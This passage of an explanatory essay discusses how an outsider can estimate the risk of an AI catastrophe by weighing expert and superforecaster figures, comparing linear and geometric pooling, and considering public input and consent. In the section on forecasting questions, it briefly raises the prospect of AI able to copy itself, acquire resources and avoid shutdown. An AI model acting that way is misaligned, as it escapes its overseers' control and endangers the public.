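Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this kind of modesty ignores relevant evidence. Being modest in this way means asking how often people who believe they reason well are right. He says you should also consider how you yourself reason and how well that has worked. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of people who think they are awake are dreaming, strict modesty would seem to imply a one-third chance that you are dreaming now. But you have evidence that you are awake, and it doesn't matter that a dreamer would claim to have it too.

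Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they count only scientists' opinions, they have already used their own judgment to decide whose opinions matter. Lewis partly accepts the challenge and gives theism a probability of 10%, largely because some very capable people believe in God. He also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject modesty this strong, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He makes an exception for the principle itself and concedes that this is inelegant.

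Lewis's better reply is to ask anyone who distrusts the experts, "How are you better?" Someone may be right that AI researchers are biased but share that bias, or know much less about AI. Lewis thinks that even people known for successfully defying expert opinion are wrong more often than right, though they do better than chance. Their dissent should make you less sure of the consensus without making you adopt their view. Yudkowsky similarly warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy thinkers will find experts inadequate every time they look.

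In the discussion of his essay, Lewis credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI. That is a reason to give Yudkowsky's views on AI more weight than the average commentator's. It supports his view that AI is likely to kill everyone less strongly, since someone can foresee that a technology will matter without being right about how it will turn out. Most outsiders have no comparable record, so his argument doesn't entitle them to trust their own analysis.

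### Are the numbers worth using?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment. Insurers, for example, have data on millions of drivers. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate the risk from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable history or theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that too few people have died from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

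Records of past accuracy don't help much either, for the reasons above. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of this risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a government must give reasons to the people whose freedom it restricts, and that an unexplained estimate of 10% doesn't meet that requirement.

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who was accurate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, and even likely to increase the danger, if nobody can estimate the risk. Their essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't tell an outsider what to believe.

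Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than a probability, because a single number doesn't show how much of it is guesswork. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6. It could be as high as 4/6, if all three hidden sides have stars, and a natural guess is 1/3. Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know.

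On this approach, two groups can give very different probabilities of a catastrophe and still agree about the evidence for it. In Lohn's example, a worried group puts the probability at 25% and a sceptical group puts it at 0.1%. Both could give the evidence for catastrophe a strength of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worried group gives the evidence against it 0.0015 and the sceptics give it 0.4995, the evidence for catastrophe makes up 25% of the worried group's total and 0.1% of the sceptics'. The groups would then do best to discuss the reasons for thinking AI is safe. But Lohn admits that experts have less practice at giving such answers than at giving probabilities, and that the rules for combining them can produce strange results.

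A rough probability may still be useful, since someone who declines to give one still has to act as if the risk were large or small. But an outsider should find out how much an estimate depends on the choices behind it.

### Building an estimate

The outsider should first choose one event and one date, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and set aside estimates of anything else. This excludes most of the best-known figures. The 2026 survey's 62%, 70% and 35% are for an event that could kill as few as 50 people. The worried and sceptical groups' 20% and 0.12% are for extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and the organisers chose those groups for their disagreement. The remaining figures are the tournament's 12% and 2.13%, and the 5% that LEAP's larger expert panel gave in 2026.

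The weighting also depends on what each group knows that the others don't. AI company staff may have seen unreleased models misbehave, while superforecasters have more practice using base rates. If the tournament's two groups had independent evidence, their combined answer would depend heavily on the prior. It would be 23% with a prior of 1%, but 2.6% with a prior of 10%. But the groups read the same background material and argued for months, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about how to interpret shared evidence. Lohn recommends averaging log odds in that situation.

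The third step is to estimate how large each group's errors are. The two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions, which supports equal weights however strongly their errors are correlated. With equal weights, geometric pooling gives 5.2%. If superforecasters are instead typically 1.5 times as far off as experts about AI, and the correlation is 0.5, they should get only 14% of the weight, and the pooled estimate rises to 9.5%. If the experts are 1.5 times as far off, perhaps because of selection, it falls to 2.8%.

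No choice of weights can remove an error that both groups share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that all these forecasters overestimate the risk. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. If the odds behind the 5.2% are double what they should be, the right answer is 2.7%, and if they are half, it is 9.8%.

### Which average should you use?

The choice between linear and geometric pooling matters a great deal for the 20% and 0.12%, but hardly at all for the 62%, 70% and 35%, which give about 56% under both rules with equal weights.

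| Weight on the 20% figure | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.35% |

For small probabilities, the pooling rule can matter as much as the weights. With equal weights, linear pooling gives a figure six times as high as geometric pooling does. Changing the weights from those in the top row to those in the bottom row makes a fourfold difference in the linear column and a 23-fold difference in the geometric column.

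Linear pooling suits a disagreement in which only one side is right. If you think the worried and sceptical worldviews are equally likely to be right, and that each group has correctly worked out the risk its own view implies, your estimate of the risk should be 10%. To stay at 0.12%, you would have to give the worried view at most a 0.6% chance of being right, which is very confident for a question this hard.

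Geometric pooling suits groups that have interpreted the same evidence with errors of similar size. Its estimate would fall from 1.7% to 0.05% if the sceptics had said one in a million, while the linear pooling estimate would stay at 10%. In the comments on the online essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's writer calls the geometric mean of odds a sound default but accepts a reasonable argument for simple averages.

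The worried and sceptical groups come closer to two rival views of the world, so linear pooling seems better for them. Geometric pooling seems better for the tournament's groups, whose members' opinions overlapped and whose medians already summarise many views. The tournament groups' figures are close enough that the choice of pooling rule matters less. The next table varies each choice in turn for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

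| Figures and weights | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13%, equal weights | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Same figures, 80% of the weight on the experts | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Same figures, 20% of the weight on the experts | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| LEAP experts 5%, superforecasters 2.13%, equal weights | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| LEAP experts 5%, superforecasters' odds doubled, equal weights | 4.6% | 4.6% |

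The last row is a guess at how superforecasters might answer now that they expect faster progress. All the results lie between 3% and 10%. In the earlier table, which used different groups and a different question, the highest figure was 46 times the lowest. Choosing the right figures to pool therefore narrowed the range more than any argument about weights could have. About 5% is a defensible estimate for an outsider with no evidence of their own, though an error shared by the groups could easily put the true risk outside the range.

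Karger advises checking whether a decision would change if you used the experts' figure instead of the superforecasters'. If a safety measure is worth its cost at both 3% and 10%, you don't need a better estimate to decide on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures. They point out that defence planners plan for attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are.

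### Can forecasters earn their weight?

An outsider could set the weights by seeing which group best predicts AI developments over the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind. They think someone who has correctly predicted several AI milestones has shown a skill that should carry over to the next ones.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AI has reached human level. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If you start with equal confidence in the two groups' views, a yes should raise your confidence in the experts' view to 90%, while a no should lower it only to 48%, because both groups expected a no. The weights could therefore stay almost unchanged for years and then shift suddenly.

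Even a clear result would mainly show who understands the pace of progress. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. Questions about dangerous behaviour may be more informative. Karger says the sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that by 2030 testers would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%, but would still be far below the worried group's.

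Questions about how society responds could also help, since the two groups disagreed about that as well. In the 2026 survey, the experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. But the wording of such questions can decide the result. On 12 June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to act would have earned no credit.

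The tests go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years. For questions that nobody can check in time, researchers can reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Narayanan and Kapoor object that once researchers publish a median, people can score well by staying close to it. That would make forecasters agree more without making them more accurate. Results on near-term questions are a good reason to adjust the weights gradually, but they can't show that a group is right about extinction.

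### What can the public contribute?

The public's probabilities are poorly suited to pooling. According to Karger, the tournament's follow-up survey asked about AI separately, and the public's median for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The survey gave example probabilities, and when the researchers removed the lowest, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

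Including the public's answers can badly distort an estimate. The geometric mean of the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.1%. Adding the public's 2% with equal weight raises it to 1.3%, but replacing that 2% with 1 in 30 million lowers it to about 1 in 6,300. Linear pooling is less sensitive here, giving 1.8% with the first public figure and 1.1% with the second. An outsider would do better to leave the public's number out and ask people what they have noticed.

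People who use AI may notice failures before its developers do. If patients report that a medical chatbot keeps recommending dangerous doses, their reports are evidence about the chance of an accident that kills 50 people, but they have much less bearing on the chance of extinction, which would probably happen in some other way. Distrust of AI companies can also be evidence about the risk if it rests on something specific, such as a company hiding test results. An outsider should then give that company's experts less weight. If people would distrust any AI company whatever it did, their distrust is not evidence about the risk.

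Experts have no special authority on the separate question of how much risk is acceptable. A commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of official British advice to drink no more than 14 units of alcohol a week. Experts know what alcohol does to people's health, but they can't tell a drinker how much health to give up for pleasure. Attitudes to AI risk also vary. One of the sceptics in the institute's project said that 1% was a high risk. Another participant thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

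Consent is another reason to listen to the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that the specialists in MIT's Delphi survey thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with them. The people who would suffer most from a disaster therefore have little control over whether it happens. A surgeon who correctly puts the risk of an operation at 3% still needs the patient's permission. Similarly, being right about the risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't entitle a company to impose that risk on everyone else. Refusing consent doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, so it should affect what the company may do, but not the risk estimate.

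Consent also has to be informed, so people who have never considered the risk have not agreed to it by staying silent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the argument also applies to restrictions on AI, which burden people who haven't agreed to them, such as those who would benefit from openly available models. Billions of people will never all agree, so governments have to settle for something weaker than individual consent, such as an elected parliament's decision. An AI researcher and a shop assistant can have equal votes in electing that parliament even if only the researcher's estimate of the risk deserves any weight.
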